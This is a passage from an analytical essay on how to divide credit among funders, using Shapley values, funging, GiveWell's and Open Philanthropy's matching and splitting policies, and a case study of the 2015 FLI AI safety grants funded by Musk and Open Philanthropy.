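This compromise is reasonable, but only part of it comes from the Shapley value. Sempere separately sets the price halfway between the least GiveWell would accept and the most the donor would pay. He also has to calculate the shares twice, once with each party's values, because the two disagree about how much good the money does. Funders who disagree about whether an organization did good or harm likewise have no agreed total to divide.

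### Who counts as a contributor

So far only funders have received credit, but research also needs people to do it. If we add a founder to the first example, and nothing happens without both the founder and A, then the founder and A get 43.3 each, and B and C get 6.7 each. A's share nearly halves. The ratio of A's share to B's also changes, from 8:1 to 6.5:1, so we can't calculate the funders' shares first and scale them down for the founder later. Adding the founder doesn't change the three funders' counterfactual differences, which is an advantage of that measure.

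NunoSempere accepts that the choice of which contributors to count greatly affects each one's share. If saving a life requires a charity, an evaluator, a philosopher who popularizes the idea and a donor with $5,000, the donor gets credit for a quarter of a life and would have to give $20,000 to get credit for a whole one. With a hundred necessary contributors, the donor would have to give $500,000.

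One of his calculations shows how much this can change a real funder's share. He imagines Open Philanthropy paying for 250 projects a year and ten smaller foundations paying for 20 each, with each project worth 1% less than the one ranked above it. Open Philanthropy supplies more than half of the money but gets 7.9% of the credit. The calculation apparently treats the projects as contributors too, since Open Philanthropy gets only 50% when it is the sole funder. If we count only the eleven funders, its share is about 41% under the same assumptions.

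The best approach is to fix the list of contributors before calculating Shapley values and to say whom it leaves out. If the list includes only funders, the calculation divides the value of the work among them, taking the founders and staff as given. This is sensible when the dispute is between funders, but nobody should quote the result as a funder's share of all the credit.

### One funder counted several times

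The same arithmetic causes a problem with regranting. Suppose the fourth contributor is an organization that A's money passes through, and that A could not have given without it. A and the regranter then get 43.3 each, or 86.7 together, up from the 80 that A had alone. B and C each lose a third of their credit because A's money went through another organization.

A funder's Shapley value can depend on whether we count the other contributors as one group or several. In an example from Nuño Sempere, a government spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a small nonprofit spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the nonprofit gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the nonprofit gets credit for about 45,000, and its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to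 $2.20. Sempere lists this as a defect in a 2020 post because he would like a group's credit to equal the sum of its members' credit, however we draw the boundaries.

For AI safety's early funders, Shapley's third condition solves part of the problem. If Jaan Tallinn would have given MIRI the same money directly, then SFF added nothing to any coalition, so its share is zero and including it doesn't change anyone else's. An intermediary earns credit only if it changed what happened, for example by finding a grant that the donor would have missed. Credit is harder to divide when one person both supplies money and helps run the body that distributes it. In those cases, the safest course is to count that person once.

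### Credit for gifts that nobody made

C's gain in the second example came from something C never did. NunoSempere gives a starker case, in which the British aid department can spend its $500,000 only on nets, but AMF buys them first. The department spends nothing and still gets $250,000 of credit, a quarter of the total. Similarly, when three idle people could each fill a job worth 100 units, the employer gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two who don't get the job.

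Leaving out everyone who gave nothing removes the oddest results. With the department excluded, AMF gets credit for the full $1 million. But this makes AMF look irreplaceable, which it was not, and it doesn't solve the problem with C, who did give.

One can also defend C's larger share. If C could have started the organization, A was less necessary than we thought, and most people would agree that A should get less credit. Since the shares have to add up to 100, somebody must receive what A loses. Anyone who finds C's extra credit absurd therefore has a reason to doubt that credit should always add up to a fixed total. If credit means praise, I think the objection succeeds, because a funder who stayed out deserves no thanks for having been able to act. The result is less strange as a measure of how much the outcome depended on each funder.

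### Guessing the missing values

Three funders can form seven possible coalitions, only one of which existed, so the results of the other six must be guessed. The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new contributor. The seven rows for major funders on MIRI's list would make 127 coalitions, of which 126 never existed. Merging Tallinn's row with those of SFF and BERI leaves five contributors and 31 coalitions. Calculating the counterfactual difference requires only one guess for each funder.

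NunoSempere treats the large number of coalitions mainly as a computing problem, which sampling can solve. Sampling works when someone can look up or calculate each coalition's value. With five funders the computing is trivial, but it is hard to know what MIRI would have done with, say, only Thiel's and Buterin's money.

Several things make this more feasible. Errors partly average out. If A alone would have produced 40 units in the first example instead of 60, A's share falls only from 80 to 73.3. Many coalitions are also easy to value, because an organization that never opened produces nothing. An organization's early years give some evidence of what its first funders could achieve without the later ones, although its staff may have made plans expecting more money. Sempere suggests calculating the shares for a range of assumptions and weighting them by probability, as in the table for C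 above. If a funder's share runs from 20 to 70 across plausible assumptions, it is more accurate to report that range than a single figure.

### Credit does not settle what to fund

NunoSempere claims that if every donor maximizes Shapley value per dollar, the group does as much good as possible. The philosopher Toby Ord replied by changing the Alice and Bob example, in a comment Sempere quotes in his second post. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into P. Alice can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the first and 10 for the second, so if she applies the method naively, she funds her own project and does 5 units less good.

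Ord's remedy is to treat Bob's payment as settled and count only people whose decisions are still open. Alice is then the only contributor, so her Shapley value equals the counterfactual difference she makes. Sempere worries that this rewards people for committing early, because Bob could fund a favorite project to draw in Alice's money. This is a good reason for Alice to care about her reputation, but it affects her choice only if Bob or others will respond to what she does.

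Sempere also tests the method on Parfit's first rescue, where the fifth rescuer could save ten people elsewhere. With his inputs, that person's Shapley value is 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying, so the method correctly favors leaving. The value is higher because leaving raises the total from 100 lives to 110, and each of the five gets a fifth of the increase. Choosing the larger share here is the same as choosing the larger total, which can be done with a counterfactual comparison, without calculating shares.

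The comments under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* contain a case closer to research funding. Three teams could each try to develop a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 units and has an independent 50% chance of success, and a vaccine is worth 8 however many teams succeed. On average, net of costs, one attempt is worth 4 − 2 = 2, two are worth 6 − 4 = 2, and three are worth 7 − 6 = 1. If all three teams try, each has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so each might conclude that it should take part, even though the third attempt lowers the total from 2 to 1.

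One commenter answered that a positive share only shows that taking part beats doing nothing, and that each team should compare taking part with its other options. Another pointed out that teams with the same goal could talk and agree that one should stay out. David Manheim, who wrote the post to defend Shapley values, conceded in the discussion that they were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, though he still thought donors reason badly about how others will respond to what they do.

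### Simpler ways to divide the credit

The Shapley value requires so much guessing that a simpler rule would be welcome. To compare some possible rules on the first example, suppose A gave $100,000 as seed money and B and C each gave $450,000 ten years later.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars given | 10.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Dollars, plus 10% for each year earlier | 22.4 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
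| Dollars divided by the chance of success when given | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Banzhaf index | 80.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Shapley value | 80.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Dollar shares can be calculated from a complete ledger alone, and splitting a funder in two doesn't change them. But they are a poor guide to credit whenever an organization needs a minimum sum to open. In a money version of Serrano's voting example, a project needs $5.1 million and has offers of $4.6 million, $4.6 million, $500,000 and three of $100,000. Any two of the first three donors can fund the project, and the last three never affect whether it is funded. The Shapley value therefore gives a third of the credit to each of the first three and none to the others, so the $500,000 offer gets as much credit as each $4.6 million offer. Dollar shares usually understate the credit for a seed gift too, because the sum is small and everything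 later depends on it.

Adding a yearly percentage, like interest, gives early donors more, but somebody has to choose the rate. At 10% a year A gets 22.4, and bringing A to 80 would take about 43%. No rate is right for every gift, because early gifts aren't always necessary. A seed gift that three other people were ready to make would get the same increase as one that nobody else would have considered.

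The rule based on risk works like investment in a new company, where early investors get more shares for the same money than later ones. *Toward Impact Markets* proposes a similar system for charity, in which people trade certificates that represent a project's impact and the final buyers usually buy only once little risk of failure remains. In the table, A gave when the project had a 10% chance of success, and B and C gave when it had a 90% chance. Dividing each gift by that chance credits A with $1 million and B and C with $500,000 each. This rewards the seed donor for taking a risk, but it also rewards a reckless donor more than a careful one who gave the same amount to a better plan. The rule also ignores replacements, and few donors wrote down their estimate of the odds when they gave.

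The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting, is the closest relative of the Shapley value. It averages what a contributor adds to every possible coalition of the others, giving each coalition the same weight. The two methods give the same results in the first example. In the second, where C could have started the organization, the Banzhaf figures are 60, 15 and 30, which add up to 105.

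The gap is much wider when many people are necessary. If a seed donor and nine later contributors are all essential to work worth 100 units, the Banzhaf index gives each of them about 0.2 units, or about 2 in total, because only one of the 512 possible coalitions of the other nine includes all of them. Scaling the figures up to total 100 gives each person 10, as the Shapley value does. But the scaled figures no longer satisfy additivity, so a seed donor's credit would depend on whether we assessed the organization's projects together or one at a time.

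## When funders watch one another, do their gifts add up or cancel out?

In the formula for a funder's expected difference, p, the chance that somebody else would have paid, is a fixed number. But when funders know about each other, each one's willingness to pay depends on what it expects the rest to do, and one gift can change the size of the next. Depending on the other funder's policy, a dollar given to an organization can raise its income by two dollars, one dollar, or nothing.

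### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's 2014 post *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she does best to give the charity nothing and spend her money elsewhere, and the same is true for Bob if he learns of Alice's plan. So each has a reason to hide the intention to give and wait for the other to do it.

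Some invented numbers show how much value donors can lose this way. Suppose the gap is $1 million and filling it is worth 100 units to both donors. Each also has a second choice, where $1 million would be worth 60 units to them and nothing to the other donor.

| What they do | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays, Alice waits | 160 | 100 |
| Alice pays, Bob waits | 100 | 160 |
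| Each pays half | 130 | 130 |
| Both wait, then spend the money elsewhere | 60 | 60 |

Suppose they must decide on the same day without talking, and a second $1 million would be useless to the charity. Paying gives Alice 100 whatever Bob does. Waiting gives her 60, plus another 100 if Bob pays, so waiting is better if she thinks the chance that he pays is above 40%. If both donors make the same estimate of each other's chance of paying, they can both be right only if that estimate is 40%. Each then pays 40% of the time, and the gap stays open 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, although either donor would have filled it if the other weren't there.

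A historian estimating how replaceable Alice's gift was might find that Bob had the money and liked the charity, and conclude that he would certainly have replaced it. In this example the true chance was 40%, because Bob was also hoping that Alice would pay.

GiveWell would prefer that the donors tell each other the truth and pay half each, which gives both of them 130. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment on the post that donors with similar values wouldn't mind which of them paid. One could fill the gap, and the two could choose the next-best project together. The dilemma is therefore serious only to the extent that the donors disagree about what to fund next.

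### How one gift cancels another

Funging means that one donor gives less because another has given. Suppose a charity can use $10 million, and a foundation waits for individuals to give, then pays the rest. If individuals give $4 million, the foundation gives $6 million. If one more person gives $1,000, the foundation gives $5,999,000. The charity still has $10 million, and the foundation spends the $1,000 it saved on whatever else it supports. In the notation used earlier, p is 1, d is 0, and the donor's whole difference is W, the value of the freed money.

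Funging can also be partial, as it was with the $1 million gift to SCI whose credit Sempere later divided. If GiveWell had made full use of what the donor had told it, SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million, the most that GiveWell thought it should raise. If the donor had kept quiet until everybody else had given, SCI would have had about $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million. The gift therefore raised SCI's expected income by $500,000 and freed $500,000 of other people's money for other charities.

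In a follow-up post, GiveWell offered similar terms to any donor who disagreed with its limits and emailed to say so. It would raise a charity's maximum by half of the donor's gift when allocating money that others had given it to distribute. So once a charity had reached its maximum, the effect of a gift depended partly on whether the donor had sent an email, which the charity's accounts would not show.

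In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, predicted that donors might take a couple of years to realize that a foundation was offsetting their gifts, so that their donations made no difference. He said that players in laboratory contribution games also move only gradually toward what theory predicts.

### Paying a fixed share

In 2015 GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, on how much to give to the charities that GiveWell also recommended to the public. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies. Good Ventures could fill whatever gaps individual donors left, which is funging. It could match their gifts dollar for dollar, which would let them decide how much it spent and where. Or it could commit in advance to a "fair share" of each gap, whatever anyone else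 did, which GiveWell called splitting.

GiveWell chose splitting, in which a foundation commits to fund part of a charity's gap and doesn't adjust that amount in response to other gifts. If the foundation commits $5 million to a $10 million gap, an extra $1,000 from an individual raises the charity's income by the full $1,000. GiveWell made an exception for $24.9 million of needs that it considered too important to leave to chance, and wanted Good Ventures to cover those completely. For a wider set of good opportunities, it recommended that Good Ventures cover 50%. The recommended total was about $44.4 million.

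GiveWell admitted that the 50% figure was somewhat arbitrary. It mainly wanted a number that did not depend on a forecast of individual giving, because if a foundation's share shrinks when individuals give more, their gifts still replace its money. The policy's drawback is that a charity can run short of money while a willing foundation has plenty.

Ali had not come across splitting before but thought it defensible. The large donor moves first, in public, so the small donors know how much is left to raise. He also discussed a compromise in which the foundation pays half of the gap, waits, and then pays half of whatever remains. With a $10 million gap and $3 million from individuals, the foundation would pay $5 million and later another $1 million, bringing the charity's total to $9 million. An extra $1,000 from an individual would add $500 to the charity's income.

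Something similar happens under plain splitting if the gap lasts more than a year. Suppose the foundation pays half of the remaining gap each year, and any unfunded need carries over to the next. A $100 gift today makes next year's gap $100 smaller, so the foundation gives $50 less. By the end of that year, the gift has added only $50 to the charity's total income. That falls to $25 after two years and $12.50 after three.

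The cancellation is incomplete if some unmet needs lapse, because the gift then pays for some work that would never have happened otherwise. If a fraction x of the unmet gap lapses each year and the foundation pays half of the rest, a gift of $100 eventually raises total funding by $100 × 2x ÷ (1 + x). That is $18 if a tenth of the gap lapses each year, $40 if a quarter does, and $67 if half does. An early gift may also raise what the foundation pays later, because an organization that uses it to hire people will have a larger budget to fill the next year.

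In 2014, GiveWell acknowledged that a gift one year might reduce Good Ventures' grant the next, but called the link very indirect and rough. That is probably fair for a small donor to a large malaria charity. It is less reassuring for a research organization with a handful of funders, where a $1 million gift may leave visible reserves that the next funder will ask about.

GiveWell and Good Ventures gave up the 2015 approach after a year. *Good Ventures and giving now vs later 2016 update* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) gives a very tentative guess that Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. If that is right, a small donor who shared Open Philanthropy's values and freed Good Ventures' money did more good than the charity's own figures implied, and had no reason to regret the funging.

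### Hoffman's objection

The blogger Ben Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, argued that splitting was too stingy and showed too little trust in small donors. It assumed that they would withdraw as soon as Good Ventures offered to pay for everything. Hoffman compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a given round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A good strategy is to start by cooperating and stop only if the other side cheats. In the same way, Good Ventures could have filled the gaps, surveyed the other donors, and changed course if they were leaving.

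Good Ventures' share was too low because it had far more to give than the other donors. It expected to give away about $10 billion, or $500 million a year over 20 years, while other donors gave about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015. Dividing the funding in proportion to those sums would assign about 93% (500 ÷ 540) to Good Ventures and 7% to everyone else. Hoffman thought 2015 had been an unusually good year for individual giving but still put Good Ventures' fair share well above 80%.

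I think the second argument, about size, is stronger than the first. The first relies on a bargain that thousands of small donors can't easily make or keep, and a foundation can't punish the donors who leave without also punishing those who stay. But the second argument also has a flaw. If a foundation sets its share by what others currently give, the others can shrink their share by giving less, which is the incentive GiveWell was trying to avoid. A share based on what donors could afford would avoid this, but somebody would have to estimate their wealth and how much of it they might ever give.

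Both arguments apply better to the early funders of AI safety than to the public, because a few rich donors can talk to each other, remember who gave last time, and roughly estimate each other's wealth.

### The half-of-budget practice

Open Philanthropy had a related habit with the organizations it funded directly. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, wrote that it typically avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, since an organization that depends on one funder is fragile. Sometimes it filled a funding gap only until it matched all the other donors combined. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), which announces a grant on such terms, adds that the limit also helps funders coordinate and protects the organizations' independence.

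This differs from GiveWell's splitting because the amount depends on what others give. Suppose an organization can use $3 million, and Open Philanthropy will cover what other funders don't, up to the total they give.

| Other donors give | Open Philanthropy gives | Total | Effect of another $100,000 from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | $200,000 more |
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $200,000 more |
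| $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million | None |
| $2 million | $1 million | $3 million | None |

Open Philanthropy matches each dollar from other donors up to $1.5 million, then gives a dollar less for each further dollar they give. Muehlhauser worried about both effects, because some donors would do best to "wait us out", so that the funding gap looked larger, and others to "front-run us", so that Open Philanthropy had more room to match.

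Now suppose the other donors have given $1 million and a new donor adds $100,000. The organization's income rises from $2 million to $2.2 million, so the new donor can claim to have raised $200,000. Open Philanthropy can claim the $1.1 million it paid, because the organization would have had only $1.1 million without it. Both claims are true, and both count the same $100,000 of matching money. If the new donor gave only because Open Philanthropy would match the gift, both can claim the full $200,000.

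Shapley values can be used to divide the credit between the two funders. This calculation takes the first $1 million as given and assumes that the new donor would have given anyway. Alone, the new donor adds $100,000 and Open Philanthropy adds $1 million, while together they add $1.2 million. The new donor's share is $150,000 and Open Philanthropy's is $1.05 million, so each is credited with half of the $100,000 released.

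These figures are based on the assumption that the released dollars would otherwise have gone unspent. If Open Philanthropy would have spent them elsewhere with 70% of the benefit, releasing $100,000 adds only $30,000 of benefit. The new donor's counterfactual difference falls from $200,000 to $130,000, and the Shapley value falls from $150,000 to $115,000.

The limit was never strict. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, called it "just a nervousness thing" in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, a 2021 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He said Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the money for many organizations, and sometimes 95%. He agreed that outside donations had some multiplier effect, but not one-to-one. He also described calculating a fair share by estimating how much money was available for work on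 the long-term future and what part of it belonged to Open Philanthropy. The answer was often closer to two thirds. Hoffman had recommended a similar method.

If a funder strictly limits itself to a share c of an organization's total funding, and would like to give more, each outside dollar releases c ÷ (1 − c) dollars from that funder. That is $1 at a limit of one half and $2 at two thirds. At 95% it would be $19, but that figure isn't credible, because a funder willing to go that high isn't really applying a limit. The average effect depends on the chance that the limit was holding Open Philanthropy back. If that chance was 30% and the limit was one half, an outside dollar released 30 cents on average.

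An outside donor who wants credit for Open Philanthropy's money therefore needs more evidence than the general policy. A written condition in the grant would be good evidence, as would a later increase that followed new outside gifts. Giving exactly half is weaker evidence, because Open Philanthropy may have wanted to give that amount anyway.

### Whether a first gift draws in others

Economists have tested how donors react to other people's gifts, mostly by mailing different letters to randomly chosen households. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households for a University of Central Florida campaign to fund an environmental policy center. The letters differed in how much of the goal they said the campaign had already raised, and in whether they promised refunds if it fell short.

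Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal increased contributions nearly sixfold. More households gave, and the average gift was larger. Promising a refund raised contributions by about 20%. Both results fit theories about projects that need a minimum sum. A small gift looks pointless if people expect the campaign to fail, and seed money makes success more likely. Seed money may also persuade people that someone better informed has reviewed and approved the project.

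Matching offers have had smaller effects. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List wrote to more than 50,000 past donors to an American nonprofit. Some letters included an offer to match each dollar given with one, two or three more, and others included no offer. The offer raised the chance of a gift by 22% and revenue per letter, not counting the match, by 19%. The higher match rates worked no better than one to one.

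Most of the matched gifts would have arrived without the match, which increased giving by only 19%. If letters without a match bring in $100, letters with a one-to-one match bring in about $119, and the matching donor pays another $119. The match therefore draws in an extra $19, or about 16 cents per dollar the matching donor pays. A three-to-one match draws in about 5 cents per dollar.

The matching donor's identity can also affect how much people give. In a later experiment with TechnoServe, an international development charity, Karlan and List found that a match from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation raised more than a match from an anonymous donor. This suggests that people took the foundation's involvement as a sign of the charity's quality.

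Studies of actual grants are more mixed. The study that Blattman summarized found that grants heavily displaced private donations. James Andreoni, Abigail Payne and Sarah Smith compared British charities that won lottery grants with charities that applied and lost. They found no overall displacement of other income, and larger benefits for small charities. The early AI safety organizations were small, so the British result may apply better to them, though neither study looked at organizations with only a few large backers.

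I would not apply the sixfold figure to those backers. The Florida campaign asked many households for small sums, and even the largest seed gift left a third of the goal to raise. Jaan Tallinn or Open Philanthropy could fill an organization's whole funding gap, so a large first gift might leave them with nothing to fund. They could also investigate the organization themselves or call its first funder.

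The reasoning about minimum sums does carry over. A new institute that can't open for less than $1 million is much like the Florida center, and a first gift of $600,000 may make a second donor's $400,000 worth giving. The value of a famous name probably carries over too, at least for donors without research staff. But funging works in the opposite direction, and we can't use an average from thousands of letters to predict which effect will be larger in a group of five or six people.

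### Agreeing on shares in advance

Funders can avoid some of this guessing by setting the rules before anyone pays. SFF does this with its S-process. Evaluators, called recommenders, each state how valuable a first sum of money would be to each applicant and how quickly the value falls as the applicant receives more. Software then simulates how each recommender would distribute the money, given what the others have already allocated. The funders use the results to decide their grants.

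Because the software calculates everyone's allocations together, nobody can gain by giving last. A recommender could still gain by understating the value of an applicant that others are sure to support, which is another form of the giver's dilemma. The procedure also affects which funder's name appears beside a grant. If two funders would both have paid for an organization, a grant from one is weak evidence that the other was less willing.

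SFF's matching pledges go further by tying the amount it gives to what other people give. In MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, the individual supporters as a group would have given $1.8 million without SFF, and SFF would have paid none of its $1.6 million match without them. If we count only MIRI's income, the Shapley values are $2.6 million for the supporters and $800,000 for SFF.

If the match was dollar for dollar, the first $1.6 million from individual supporters used it up and the last $200,000 drew no match. Any one supporter who gave less than $200,000 could therefore have given nothing without reducing the match. No such supporter's gift increased what SFF gave, although the supporters as a group drew the whole match. Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million match for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks, also had a limit. According to a comment on *EA Funds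 organisational update*, donors had used up the match by December 21, 2023, so later gifts drew no match.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed letting people trade credit through certificates of impact. Someone who does something good issues a certificate for it, which they can keep or sell. If they sell it, the buyer takes over the credit and the seller stops claiming it. Buyers should be willing to pay as much for a certificate as they would have paid to make the work happen. Hoffman, who credits the idea to Christiano and Katja Grace, suggests it as one way for a foundation to reward good work after the fact.

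Certificates would change the giver's dilemma. Suppose Bob fills the $1 million gap and receives the certificate in return. If Alice wants credit for the organization, she has to buy it from him. She might buy half for $500,000, which Bob can then spend on his second choice. Both end up with the 130 units they would have had by splitting the gap at the start. No two people can claim the same credit, because each part of the certificate has one owner.

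The scheme works only if Alice cares about owning the credit. If she cares only about what happens in the world, she has no reason to pay Bob for something he has already done, unless she expects that refusing would discourage him from paying next time. The price would also depend on how well each bargained, so it might not match their Shapley values. And the first owners have to agree on their shares before they can sell them, which for an organization founded in 2000 or 2005 would require agreement among the founders, staff and early donors.

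## What did Musk and Open Philanthropy each add to the 2015 research grants?

FLI's 2015 AI safety research grants are a good first test of these methods because only two funders paid for them and one published its reasoning. Elon Musk supplied most of the money, and Open Philanthropy added about a sixth of the total near the end.

### How the program came about

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a three-day conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 79 participants and credits Jaan Tallinn with paying for the whole event. After the conference, leading AI researchers called in an open letter for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Musk, who had attended the conference, then pledged $10 million. He said that leading researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them (Siegel, *Elon Musk donates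 $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015).

This was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

FLI planned to spend the pledge in stages. In its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), it offered about $6 million in the first round, for projects lasting up to three years. Nearly 300 teams applied. According to Tegmark's *AI grant results* (2015), they asked for about $100 million in total, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On July 1, FLI announced 37 winners. The awards ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million, and the largest went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research center.

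Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 raised the budget to $7,186,000. The Future of Life Institute has published inconsistent figures for the amount awarded. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, but the 37 awards listed there add up to $6.70 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy's gift is 16.5% of the budget and 18.2% of the lowest figure, so the discrepancy makes little difference here.

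Press coverage could easily leave readers thinking that Musk paid for all the grants. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, Vanian (2015) names both funders but describes the whole $7 million as part of Musk's $10 million.

### Why Open Philanthropy thought its money was needed

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, contributed. Before committing any money, Open Philanthropy followed the program from its announcement to see whether good proposals would go unfunded. Howie Lempel, a program officer, and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, reviewed the first-round applications. They concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising applications.

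Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the review panel's final meeting in late June, where they focused on the proposals whose funding depended on their decision. They settled on $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the program would have funded the extra projects without its grant. Musk was the only other source of money, and his contribution to the round had a limit of $6 million from the start. Open Philanthropy decided to give only after concluding that this limit probably wouldn't rise, even if the proposals turned out better than expected.

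The obvious replacement for Open Philanthropy's money was the other $4 million of Musk's pledge, which FLI was keeping for whichever areas turned out to be most promising (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy judged that FLI would not use the $4 million early. That is plausible but hard to check, because once FLI expected another $1 million, it had less reason to ask Musk for more. Any replacement would probably have been slow, because the program's second round came in 2018, when FLI awarded ten grants with $2 million from Musk (Conn 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

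Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the researchers would have found money outside the program, but doubted that most would. FLI had designed the competition for research that other funders would neglect, and its call for proposals said that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor candidate for government or corporate money. There were small exceptions, such as AI Impacts, which won $49,310 from FLI. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports another $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute.

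Open Philanthropy did not consider this a major concern, because it wanted the competition itself to succeed. These were the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and talented applicants who were turned down might have given up on the subject. That is a reasonable argument for making the grant, but it makes the grant's effect harder to measure, because nobody can count the researchers who would otherwise have lost interest.

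### FLI's estimate of the strong proposals

Open Philanthropy also complained about an estimate FLI had given it. Before choosing the second-round applicants, FLI asked roughly how much Open Philanthropy was likely to give. To help Open Philanthropy decide, FLI estimated the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of the reviewers. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found them strong overall but saw "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than the estimate had implied.

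Open Philanthropy attributed this to FLI's two roles. As a partner, FLI had reason to point out weaknesses in the proposals, but as a fundraiser it had reason to present the proposals favorably. Open Philanthropy called the problem minor compared with FLI's strengths and did not accuse FLI of hiding anything, since FLI had shared every proposal and the panel's written reports.

The complaint matters for credit because Open Philanthropy paid for the projects at the margin. If there were fewer very strong proposals than FLI had suggested, those projects may have been worth less per dollar than the first ones chosen.

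### How yearly payments held back Musk's money

Musk gave the money on the condition that FLI spread it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Most applicants wanted about the same amount in each year of their project, and some projects lasted only one or two years. A one-year project therefore used first-year money but none of the money for the second and third years.

Suppose every project starts in the first year, and FLI wants to spend $300,000 on one-year projects and the rest on three-year projects. These invented numbers illustrate the effect of the condition.

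| | Musk's money alone | With $300,000 from a second funder |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Year 2 | $1.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Year 3 | $1.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Total | $5.4 million | $6.3 million |

With Musk's money alone, the one-year projects use $300,000 of the first year's budget. That leaves $1.7 million a year for three-year projects, so FLI can't spend $600,000 of the $6 million. If a second funder pays for the one-year projects, FLI can put all of Musk's money into three-year projects. The second funder's $300,000 then raises total spending by $900,000. The effect is smaller for two-year projects, where each outside dollar lets FLI spend another 50 cents of Musk's money.

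Open Philanthropy's grant therefore did more than its size suggests, but probably not three times as much. Some of its money presumably went to longer projects, where it released no other funding. Open Philanthropy also got around the condition without spending grant money, by suggesting that some applicants spread their budgets over a longer period, which many agreed to do. If FLI could have saved the unspent money for a later round, the condition would have delayed some research rather than prevented it.

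### Open Philanthropy's judgment two years later

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that about eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to give. Open Philanthropy did not take credit for all eight, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

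Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers also affected the results. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed the ten would not have advanced without him, so it largely attributed the four grants to its own involvement. But the budget was fixed, so those four may have displaced other proposals, in which case the gain is only the difference in quality between the two groups. Lempel helped design the final budgets, which probably saved some value in about ten projects.

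Dividing credit by dollars leaves out this work, although the work was connected to the money. Open Philanthropy had considered contributing partly because it hoped that FLI would give a potential funder more say in the process. Most of that influence came before the grant was final, so the prospect of funding itself had an effect.

By the time Open Philanthropy assessed its grant, the program had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its researchers had organized or joined 87 workshops. But the program would have gone ahead with Musk's money alone, so Open Philanthropy thought its own effect on the growth of the field was probably relatively small. Lempel believed the results were worth the grant but was less confident that they were worth the time he had spent.

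This self-assessment is more credible than most because it gives Open Philanthropy less credit than a simple count of the extra projects would. Still, funders have a reason to overstate their own contributions, and Open Philanthropy's staff had personal ties to several applicants.

According to the review, eight of the grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community, who Open Philanthropy thought were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. This is also a reason to lower estimates of what the two funders achieved together, whichever of them paid for those grants.

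### Dividing the credit

To divide the credit, we can treat the value of the research as proportional to the money spent on it. The program is then worth $7.186 million, and Musk's money alone would have produced $6 million of that. To calculate the Shapley value, we also have to guess what Open Philanthropy would have funded without Musk. The table shows three possibilities.

| What Open Philanthropy would have funded without Musk | Musk's counterfactual difference | Open Philanthropy's Shapley value | Open Philanthropy's share |
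|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $7.186 million | $0.593 million | 8% |
| The same $1.186 million | $6.000 million | $1.186 million | 17% |
| A program half the size, $3.593 million | $3.593 million | $2.390 million | 33% |

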